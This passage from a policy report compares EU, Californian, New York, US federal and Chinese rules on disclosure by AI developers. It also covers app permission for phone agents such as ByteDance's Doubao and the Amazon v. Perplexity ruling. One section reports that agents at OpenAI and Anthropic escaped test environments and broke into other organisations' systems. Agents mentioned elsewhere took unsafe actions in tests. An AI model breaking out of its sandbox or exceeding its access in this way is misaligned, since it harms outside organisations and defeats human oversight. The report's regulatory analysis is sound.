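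| Disclosure | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework for the largest models | Goes to the regulator; public summary only if "necessary" | Public | Public |
| Safety report on a new large model | Goes to the regulator; public summary only if "necessary" | Public | Public |
| Summary of training data | Public | Public, under a separate law | Not in the RAISE Act |
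| Notice that a person is dealing with an AI | Required, for agents too | Not in SB 53 | Not in the RAISE Act |
| System card or safety tests for an agent product | Voluntary for most agents | Voluntary | Voluntary |

### What Brussels receives and what the public sees

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. Every developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks or loss of control over the AI. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing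 operations.

These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began have a transition period, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety chapter, and the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) covers ordinary documentation. Most of the paperwork goes to the AI Office:

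| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The full text, within five business days of its approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| Model report | The full report, normally by the day of release | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
| Technical documentation | Whatever it asks for and needs | Nothing, though signatories should consider publishing it |
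| Serious incident reports | A first report within two to 15 days | Nothing |

The full model report is far more detailed than a typical system card. It contains all test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. The developer must justify its decision to release the model and describe its plans for developing the model over the next six months. It must also hand over the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything. The public knows the purported system prompt for OpenAI's Operator only from an unofficial copy.

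The Code's requirement to publish summaries is weak. Signatories publish them only "if and insofar as necessary", may remove commercial secrets, and need not publish one for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier model already judged safe. A developer could probably follow the Code and publish very little. Even the unconditional duty to summarise training content has had modest results. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* describes the disclosures as vague.

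### How far the EU rules reach agents

The Code's safety chapter applies to models, not the products built on them. Samwald and colleagues still expect developers to consider the software a model is likely to run in, and they list the ability to operate a computer as a possible source of risk. A developer must update its model report if the model's tools or uses change enough to undermine the original safety case. If OpenAI gave Dots much wider powers over bank accounts, the AI Office might therefore receive an updated report. That report would deal with large-scale harm and would not cover smaller mistakes, such as an agent paying for lunch at an old address.

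The incident rules have a similar gap. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The last category might cover an agent that emptied someone's savings account, or one that posted a user's address in a restaurant review, if the breach of privacy were serious enough.

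The European Commission has also published guidance on agents, though it calls its views on them "only preliminary". The Act does not define "AI agent", but agents can count as AI systems under it, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as a systemic risk.

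As AAIF points out, a company that builds an agent on someone else's model can't rely on the model developer's compliance. It may legally be the agent's provider, with its own duties. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the company should begin by listing every action the agent can take in the outside world, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A customer would learn more from that list than from most of the documents in the AI Agent Index, but the company could keep it in its compliance files instead of publishing it. The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, which are unlikely to include ordering food.

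### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of chatbots, voice assistants and agents that deal directly with people to tell those people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The rule applies to models and companies of any size.

The duty can protect people who never chose to use the agent. If an agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the person who answers is dealing with an AI and probably can't tell. Whether the duty applies is less clear when the agent orders food through an app. The Slovenian regulator AKOS applies it only where the system communicates directly with a human being, and an agent that taps "order" communicates with software, so the kitchen staff would probably not need to be told. It is also unclear whether an email to the restaurant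 would count as direct communication.

OpenAI's usage rules for ChatGPT agent already forbade users to conceal the AI's role. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to build a notice into the product telling people that they are interacting with an AI. The Commission approved its final guidelines on the article on 20 July, and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that they contain specific wording on agents.

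The article also requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, a duty that resembles the Chinese labelling rules. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to a European Commission press release (2026).

The AI Office enforces Article 50 when the same company provides both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. National authorities handle most other products, which should include agents such as Opera's Neon that run mainly on other companies' models. An Article 50 notice is useful to someone talking to an agent on the phone, but it contains no information on how often the agent makes mistakes.

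### California and New York

California's SB 53 imposes a stronger duty to publish than the EU's Code. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

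A large developer must update its framework every year (ZwillGen, 2025). When it releases a new model covered by the law, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must publish the summary even if it considers one unnecessary.

California also receives some material in confidence. Developers submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office.

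The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in ways such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An agent that made $10 million in unwanted purchases would do only 1% of that damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

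New York's RAISE Act is now similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The maximum for later violations is $3 million. California's cap is $1 million per violation, so fines under either law would not seriously hurt a company of OpenAI's size.

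New York could still go further than California. Developers will have to file disclosures with the state as well as publish risk documents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new office in the state's financial regulator can write more rules. The federal government may try to block both states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

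Neither state law requires a company to publish a separate report when it gives an existing model a browser and a payment card. If OpenAI released ChatGPT agent today, its system card would still be voluntary, except for any parts about a new model.

The dates also limit how much of this documentation the laws can explain. The AI Agent Index used documents public by 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its system card for ChatGPT agent in July 2025, before the EU's duties for models began. Companies may have been preparing for the rules, but Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks since 2023. The laws mostly require what the big labs were already doing. They may matter more in future if companies want to publish less, because the laws would prevent it.

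### The federal early-access framework

The US federal government has sought access to models for itself rather than requiring developers to publish information about them. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the resulting system works like licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

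In early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials test agents as well as models, or what result would delay a release. China at least publishes the method for its security assessment, including the pass marks.

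### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies made this public in July. They had told the Commission privately beforehand, according to an official quoted in *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, a repost on an anonymous site. Reuters separately reported on 31 July that the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

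Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on a report by Euronews. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office's requests to AI developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

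The system cards and frameworks were evidently not detailed enough to answer these questions. Neither kind of document necessarily explains how a particular test environment failed.

According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can now fine companies for incomplete or misleading answers and, if the answers aren't enough, demand access to a model and even its source code. Before August, it depended on companies cooperating voluntarily. IAPP reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Mythos.

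Stanciuc writes that Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this puts internal testing outside the Act's scope. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. Signatories of the Code accept that risk assessment covers a model's development before release, which helps the Commission's case, but a voluntary code can't override an exemption in the Act.

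None of the AI laws described here required the two companies to tell the public about the breaches. The Code's incident reports go to the AI Office and California's go to a state office, just as Chinese companies report security incidents to Chinese authorities.

### Chinese companies that sell or release models abroad

No Chinese company had signed the Code of Practice by September 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* then listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had not signed. About 190 organisations had signed a separate code on labelling AI content, but Chinese model developers had not, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). The only Chinese-funded signatory the article names is the computer maker Lenovo.

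The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a model or AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that hasn't signed must still comply, and must demonstrate this in some other way. Fortune (2026) names DeepSeek among the companies that the AI Office's new staff will monitor. In August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). It did not identify them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026), so it is unclear whether any were Chinese.

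Open release removes some duties. Developers of models under a free and open licence can skip the ordinary technical documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Huxiu article claims that leading Chinese models with at least 70 billion parameters, or weights, have to meet the systemic-risk duties even if they are open. But the Act's presumption depends on computation, which can be estimated from a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text:

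- A model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ operations after about 24 trillion tokens.
- A model with nine billion parameters, the size of Z.ai's phone agent, needs about 185 trillion.

A large Chinese model could well exceed the threshold, but Z.ai's phone agent almost certainly doesn't, and its MIT licence may exempt it from most of the remaining documentation requirements. Article 50 has no exemption for open-source systems, according to Huxiu, so a European company that turned the phone agent into a product would have to tell people they were dealing with an AI.

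These rules matter because European companies use Chinese models. Siemens, for instance, is building Alibaba's Qwen into its industrial design software. Huxiu suggests that Chinese developers face conflicting demands from European rules and Chinese limits on exporting advanced model weights. This conflict seems a weak reason to refuse a code on content labels, which doesn't involve handing over weights, but a better reason to worry about the AI Office's power to demand access to a model.

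The American state laws also make no exception for foreign companies. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to AlgeriaTech News' *What the RAISE Act Does*. ByteDance and Alibaba easily exceed the $500 million revenue threshold, so their duties would depend mainly on whether one of their models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the same rule of thumb, a 70-billion-parameter model would need about 240 trillion training tokens to reach that compute threshold. Many Chinese models probably fall below it. A state would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in America.

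### Publication and filing compared

Western companies publish safety information, but they also file some with governments, as Chinese companies do. Anthropic sends its full model report to EU regulators in Brussels and its assessments of internal risks to the state of California, and the US federal government may see its models before customers do. The EU's Code is closer to Chinese filing than to SB 53, because the regulator gets the evidence and the public may get a summary.

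California requires developers of the largest models to publish a safety framework and a summary of risk results, while China requires public filing numbers and content labels. Chinese filing applies to services that could sway public opinion, including those of small companies, whereas the Western safety duties apply only to a few developers of very large models. HubSpot can sell an agent without sending anyone a safety report, which fits the AI Agent Index's finding that Western makers of business software disclose little.

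Chinese regulators can also delay a launch by rejecting a filing. The EU's AI Office receives a model report by the day of release, but developers don't need its approval to release the model, though it can act later.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gives an early indication of how Western law affects a Chinese developer. Z.ai released the weights after the AI Office's powers began, but the model card still had no safety section. The omission may be legal. The model may fall below the systemic-risk threshold, or Z.ai may have sent the AI Office a report that the public can't see.

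## Permission from the apps that an agent operates

Filing rules and disclosure laws do not settle whether an agent may operate another company's app. In China, this question became urgent in December 2025, when ByteDance put its Doubao assistant on a phone and some of the country's biggest apps blocked it. The dispute has since led to an unusual safety document, a public list of apps that the agent must not operate.

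### The first Doubao phone

ByteDance launched the assistant on 1 December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a 3,499-yuan (about $495) prototype from the Chinese phone maker ZTE. The official video showed the assistant comparing prices and booking restaurants across rival companies' apps, including Taobao, JD.com and Dianping, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025).

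The assistant could do this because the phone gave it an Android permission called INJECT_EVENTS, which lets software simulate touches in any app. Android reserves this permission for system software, so an agent downloaded from an app store can't obtain it. Such an agent usually relies instead on accessibility services, which Android offers mainly for disabled users and which the phone's owner has to switch on. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) quotes an expert as saying that ByteDance's assistant had been set up as if it were part of the operating system.

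Within days, people who used the assistant to run WeChat began seeing a warning about an abnormal login environment, and the app logged them out. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users of their apps to turn the assistant off before continuing. Taobao, the payment app Alipay and Tencent's game Honor of Kings also restricted it, according to an AI-generated digest of Caixin's article. WeChat denied taking any deliberate action and suggested that the assistant had set off its existing security controls. That is possible, since fraudsters also commonly use software that imitates touches.

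ByteDance disabled the assistant's ability to operate WeChat and defended itself in a series of statements:

- **3 December.** The Doubao team denied any hacking. It said that the assistant used INJECT_EVENTS only with the user's explicit consent, did not make payments or verify identity for the user, and did not store screen content in the cloud or train models on it.
- **5 December.** ByteDance announced three limits. It would restrict automated operations that collect points or rewards, further limit the assistant in banking and payment apps, and suspend it in some competitive games "to ensure fairness", as China Daily put it.
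- **13 December.** The team answered videos claiming that the assistant could read images straight from the phone's graphics memory and capture protected screens, such as a bank's keyboard. It replied that the assistant used Android's ordinary screenshot function and respected the tag with which apps protect a screen, according to GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025).

The first statement is hard to reconcile with ByteDance's white paper, which requires a second confirmation for financial operations and so implies that the assistant may carry out some of them. Anyone with the phone could easily test the third statement by opening a bank's keyboard and asking the assistant what is on the screen.

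Chinese media also reported that regulators had summoned ByteDance executives over cybersecurity, data security and competition. An unnamed source told the Chinese outlet Jiwei that this was untrue, according to TechNode. The 5 December limits therefore look more like a concession to app owners than the result of an official order, though officials could have applied pressure privately.

### The second phone and its list

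ByteDance's second phone, the NaviX Ultra, went on sale on 16 September 2026. Its assistant first tries to connect to an app through a protocol the app supports, and simulates taps only if the app supports none, according to Huxiu's *被半个互联网拒绝，豆包手机有解吗？* (2026). ByteDance also began to ask app owners for permission under its own Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP).

SAEP lets an app's owner refuse all automated operation or only certain actions. 证券时报's *豆包AI助手推出SAEP协议* lists taking screenshots, simulating input, changing content, publishing, deleting, and claiming rewards as examples. A delivery app could let the assistant search for lunch but forbid it to post a review. The owner can declare its choice through the protocol or by answering an email from ByteDance, with the same effect. The owner can refuse at any time, and ByteDance then adds the app to its list.

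The default changed after a 30-day notice period:

| Owner's reply | 14 September to 14 October | After 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | The assistant may operate the app | The assistant may operate the app |
| Refuses | No operation | No operation |
| Doesn't reply | No operation | ByteDance gradually opens the app to the assistant, according to the app's risk level |

*“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026), a report in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻, describes a reporter's test of the phone on its first day on sale. The assistant could not post, order food or shop inside WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan or Taobao, but it readily used ByteDance's own products. ByteDance had exempted its own apps and the phone's built-in apps from the notice period. This gave ByteDance's shopping and video services a head start, although rivals could have joined them by agreeing to take part.

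Most of the important rivals refused permission. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) counted 65 apps connected with Tencent, 23 with Alibaba, 14 with the video company Kuaishou and 11 with Meituan. These four groups account for 113 of the 151 refusals (75%). The rest include two large banks and the three big telecom operators. Huxiu counted 155 refusals and noted that JD.com and the travel company Ctrip were not on the list.

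The effect is larger than the number of apps suggests. The assistant can't order a user's usual lunch through Meituan, reply to a colleague on WeChat or pay with Alipay. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, wrote that models could now operate a smartphone, but that apps so far mostly wouldn't let them.

Asking permission hasn't ended the technical conflicts either. On 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Honor of Kings warned them about their device and logged them out. ByteDance said that its assistant had not operated any of Tencent's games. If that is true, the game was reacting to the phone rather than to the agent's actions. Neither company has confirmed the cause.

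### What Chinese law requires

Dual authorization is the principle that an agent needs consent from both the user and the app it operates. It appears more clearly in industry guidance than in law. On the day the first Doubao phone came out, a Chinese committee on cloud computing standards published guidelines that prohibit agents from bypassing an app's verification measures by imitating a user. According to Li, Lv and Zheng, the committee acknowledged that a robust system of dual authorization would take time to build. Other Chinese industry standards discourage agents from using accessibility permissions to operate third-party apps. Such standards are voluntary, but a court may consult them when deciding what counts as fair conduct in the industry.

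SAEP only partly meets the principle of dual authorization. The assistant does not operate an app whose owner refuses, but if an owner has not replied by the end of the notice period, ByteDance treats the silence as permission. The owner of a small app may never have seen the email. On a strict reading of the principle, the assistant should not operate the app until that owner agrees.

Tencent's user agreement for WeChat forbids users from logging in to or using the service through third-party software, plug-ins or systems that Tencent has not authorised. This rule very probably covers a phone agent that operates WeChat by tapping the screen. But the agreement is between Tencent and the user, so Tencent can suspend the user's account much more easily than it can sue the agent's developer, such as ByteDance, for breach of contract.

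**Unfair competition.** Against another company, Tencent would more likely use the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, whose amended version took effect in October 2025. Its internet clause forbids businesses to use technical means to obstruct or disrupt products that others lawfully provide online. The clause names certain practices and ends with a catch-all, as 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026) explains. The amended law also forbids businesses to obtain data that another business lawfully holds by evading its technical protections. One of the practices named in the internet clause is maliciously making one's product incompatible with someone else's, and ByteDance could argue that Tencent is doing this by blocking its phone. Tencent would answer that it blocks simulated taps for security, which is not malicious.

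最高人民法院 (2026), the Supreme People's Court, published a model case in September in which a court applied the catch-all to simulated taps. A company sold food couriers a device that connected to their phones, refreshed a delivery platform's list of orders and accepted jobs much faster than a human courier could, without anyone touching the screen. A court in Guangzhou ordered the seller to pay the platform's operators three million yuan (about $440,000), because the device harmed the platform, its merchants, its customers and the couriers who didn't use it.

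ByteDance's assistant also taps the screen for its user and can evade a platform's rules. Unlike a courier's device, which takes jobs from other couriers, an agent that orders a sandwich takes nothing from other customers. An agent that grabs limited coupons or wins ranked games would be much closer to the courier's device. ByteDance restricted roughly these activities in December 2025, nine months before the court published the case.

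Another of the nine model cases may worry agent makers more. The court held that a company competed unfairly when it converted another company's online product, systematically replaced the product's core functions, and added its own services for profit. Taobao could make a similar argument if an assistant read its product pages, presented the results in the assistant's own window and sold advertising beside them. Taobao would have a weaker case against an assistant that only tapped "buy" in the Taobao app.

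Neither case is about an AI agent. *智能体第一案，判了什么*, an article on the news site TMTPost, discusses a judgment that may prove a closer precedent and calls it China's "first agent case". Model cases guide lower courts but don't bind them, so a judge could still treat phone agents differently.

**Personal information.** A user can agree to let ByteDance process a screenshot that shows their own address, but it's unclear whether they can agree on behalf of a friend whose message is on the same screen. China's Personal Information Protection Law exempts people who handle information for personal or family affairs, which probably protects the user but not a company that receives the screenshot on its servers. ByteDance's promise not to store screen content reduces the risk but doesn't settle the legal question, because the law also covers collecting and transmitting information.

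Liu Xiaochun, a law professor quoted by China Daily, takes a more favourable view of agents. Liu regards an agent's use of a third-party app as a lawful expression of the user's wishes if the user has explicitly authorised the agent and it complies with the rules on personal information. On this view, the agent doesn't need the app's consent, but the personal information rules are hard to meet for any agent that reads private chats.

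### Security or traffic

App owners give security as their main reason for refusing agents. The state broadcaster CCTV argued, in a report that 华龙网 reprinted as *豆包手机助手，为何被百余款App“拒绝”？* (2026), that nobody has yet settled who is responsible if malware takes over an authorised agent or the agent leaks private data. A bank that can't tell an agent's taps from a thief's also loses one of its ways to detect fraud. Tencent's own tests support these concerns to some extent, since ByteDance's model sometimes took unsafe actions in them.

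Shopping and delivery apps also have money at stake. They earn advertising revenue while people browse, and they decide which products people see first. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest meal skips the advertisements and takes over that decision. The app then only fulfils the order, a role Huxiu compares to that of a back office. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer at the security firm Knownsec, told Li, Lv and Zheng that internet companies regard user data as their lifeline and don't want other companies' software to have such powerful permissions.

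A rival phone helps separate the two motives. In October 2026 the startup StepFun released an early version of the STEPX Neo, whose agent uses only functions that businesses have chosen to open to it. It does not read the screen or simulate taps. Huxiu reports that nearly a hundred companies agreed to take part, including Alipay, Meituan and some Tencent businesses that had refused ByteDance. These earlier refusals were therefore not objections to agents as such. A programming interface lets the app's owner define exactly what the agent may do and who is liable, which is a real security advantage.

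But the functions that the app companies opened also suit their commercial interests. Meituan lets StepFun's agent arrange errands but not order food, which is Meituan's best-known service. Errands and food orders both involve an address, a payment and a courier, so security alone doesn't explain the distinction well. WeChat is also missing from StepFun's list. An engineer quoted by Huxiu expects companies to be able to negotiate over commissions, but not over the customer relationships, data and power to recommend products that they have built up over years.

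Agent makers frame app permission as a question of users' rights. In its statement of 5 December, ByteDance opposed blanket bans that deny people the legitimate use of AI. Liang Chenying, who teaches at a police college in Shanghai, argues that letting an app refuse an agent would give the app a second veto over the user's own device. *AI开放接入已成全球竞争规则，AI智能体操作手机不需要平台“二次点头”* (言, 2026) reports and supports this view, accepting stronger authorisation only for highly sensitive matters such as personal safety and major property interests.

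This argument is strongest when only the user bears the risk. For example, a person may choose to risk an agent ordering the wrong lunch. The argument is weaker when a bank has to refund a fraudulent transfer, or when the agent reads a friend's messages. ByteDance also has commercial interests on both sides, because it wants people to start purchases in Doubao, while its video app Douyin depends on people watching advertisements.

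The CCTV report compares SAEP to robots.txt, the file that lists which of a website's pages search engines should not copy. Early website owners also objected to search engines, and this voluntary convention eventually settled much of the conflict. Zheng Senwen, an engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, expects SAEP to help platforms distinguish authorised agents from malicious software and to make negotiation cheaper. The comparison leaves out a difference in incentives. Search engines sent visitors to the websites that let them in, whereas an agent may bring an app orders but reduce the number of people who view its pages.

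### Amazon v. Perplexity

The leading American case began in November 2025, when Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's agents could not use the store. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

In March 2026 a district court in California issued a preliminary injunction that would have kept Perplexity's assistant, Comet, out of customers' Amazon accounts until the trial. The judge had indicated that the case was close, but found strong evidence that Comet entered those accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". This reasoning in effect requires dual authorization, from both the user and the app. A higher court suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal.

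On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote the opinion for the three judges, and the reasoning depends on how Comet works:

1. The browser runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
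3. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, and the browser on the user's computer carries them out.
4. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The hacking law punishes a person or company that "accesses" a computer without authorisation. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. Perplexity did not access Amazon's servers merely by sending instructions to the tool. Because Amazon would probably lose on this point, the judges did not need to decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary.

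Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case in which the same court held the company Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had consented. Smith replied that the court in that case had assumed, without examining the question, that Power accessed Facebook. The law also carries criminal penalties, so judges must resolve real ambiguity in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking it, Comet's users might be criminally liable for helping, which Smith doubted Congress had intended.

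The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it created security risks. Its expert's declaration gave only one security example involving a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Chinese app owners who make the security argument might also be asked for specific evidence.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The August ruling therefore stands, and the lawsuit returns to the district court, where Amazon could still win with different evidence or other claims.

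In China, 言 overstates the August ruling by citing it as proof that agents don't need a platform's consent. The judges decided only what "access" meant on the facts before them and expressly left open other kinds of liability. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who shop with Comet, and Tencent could likewise close accounts under WeChat's terms, but both companies would be reluctant to punish their own customers.

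The ruling also depends on where the agent runs. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as covering agents that run on a shopper's own machine. ByteDance's assistant has a similar design: it taps on the user's own phone and uses models in the cloud. ChatGPT agent used a browser on OpenAI's computers, and Z.ai's AutoGLM app used phones in the cloud. In those last two designs, the developer's machines contact the shop, so an American court could more easily find that the developer had accessed the shop's site.

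### How agents identify themselves to websites

The Amazon dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to a website to identify its software. Perplexity chose not to indicate in Comet's string that an agent was at work, so Amazon could not easily recognise and block the agent. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon's first successful block.

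Even an honest user-agent string is weak evidence, because any program can copy it. OpenAI's technical help for ChatGPT agent described a stronger method, based on an internet standard for signing web requests:

1. OpenAI keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key at a fixed web address.
2. For each request, the agent's browser signs certain details, such as the name of the website and the time, with the private key.
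3. The request carries the signature and names ChatGPT as the signer.
4. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature. If someone has forged the request or altered the signed details, the check fails.

A shop could use the signature on ChatGPT agent's requests to admit the agent while blocking unknown bots, or to refuse it reliably. The signature proves that a request came from OpenAI's agent, but not that the user approved a purchase or that no one has misled the agent with a planted instruction.

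Signing requests is harder for an agent that runs in the user's own browser. Its developer would have to put a secret key on millions of computers, where people could extract it, or sign each request remotely. Each request also includes the user's ordinary login, so it looks like it comes from a known customer. This design, which helped Perplexity get the injunction lifted, is therefore the hardest for websites to recognise.

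SAEP works in the opposite direction, with the app's developer declaring preferences that ByteDance's assistant is supposed to follow. But the app doesn't receive a signature that would let it check who is tapping, so Tencent has to trust ByteDance to comply or keep looking for signs of automation, as its security controls apparently already do. Z.ai's AutoGLM gave websites even less information, since the AI Agent Index found no sign that it marked its requests as automated.

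### Permission in the published documents

These disputes have left clear traces in what developers publish:

| Agent | How it gets access | What its developer publishes about permission | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao phone assistant | System permission and simulated taps, or a protocol the app supports | A list of apps that refuse, updated every Wednesday; three restricted categories; statements on Android permissions | Why each app refused, and how ByteDance ranks the risk of those that didn't reply |
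| StepFun's STEPX Neo | Functions that businesses open to it | The companies taking part | Why some of a company's services are missing |
| ChatGPT agent (withdrawn) | Browser on OpenAI's computers | How websites can verify its signed requests | Which websites refused it |
| Perplexity's Comet | The user's own browser | An account of its design, in court | When a website is dealing with the agent and not the user |

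Buyers can check ByteDance's list before they pay for the phone to see which tasks it can't do. The list is also easier to verify than most safety claims, because a user can ask the assistant to operate a listed app and see whether it declines. But the list is based on what app owners want, not on what is dangerous. It includes DeepSeek and Kimi as well as banks, though a mistaken question to a chatbot does far less harm than a mistaken bank transfer. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, had already forbidden scripts that imitate manual use of its products.

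The three categories that ByteDance announced in December 2025 also serve different aims. Limits in banking apps protect the user's money, while limits on games and reward collection mainly protect other players and the companies that pay for the rewards. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT agent concentrated on harmful tasks such as fraud and on decisions that need a human. Pressure from app owners probably explains much of this difference, since ByteDance announced its categories within days of apps first blocking its agent.

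The dispute over access to apps gives ByteDance a reason to publish safety results, so it can't explain why the Chinese documents contain so few. Figures on how rarely its assistant makes a wrong payment would answer the app owners' main public objection. ByteDance has instead offered the owners a way to refuse access.

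## Control of many accounts by one operator

App owners have another reason to distrust simulated taps, because software that can operate one phone for its owner can also operate hundreds for someone who wants to cheat the app. In bulk account control, one operator uses software to run many accounts or devices at once. The Chinese term is *qunkong* (群控), or "group control", and Chinese courts and police were dealing with the practice years before ByteDance put an agent on a phone.

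The operator may own shelves of real phones or rent virtual ones in the cloud. A restaurant seeking a better rating on a delivery app could buy several hundred five-star reviews from the operator. Other customers buy followers and likes, or pay for advertisements that reach strangers through chat apps. Some operators work for themselves, collecting coupons meant for new users. Fraudsters use the accounts to approach victims anonymously.

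Honest businesses also control many devices or accounts. App makers test their products on dozens of phone models, and a chain of shops may run an account for each branch. Z.ai trained its phone agent in thousands of virtual environments at once.

### Real names and free milk tea

Real-name registration is one of two features of the Chinese internet that make fake accounts especially valuable. The National People's Congress' *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) requires companies that offer messaging, online shopping, games or livestreaming to obtain their users' real identities. It also bars people from applying for more phone cards or opening more bank accounts than state rules allow.

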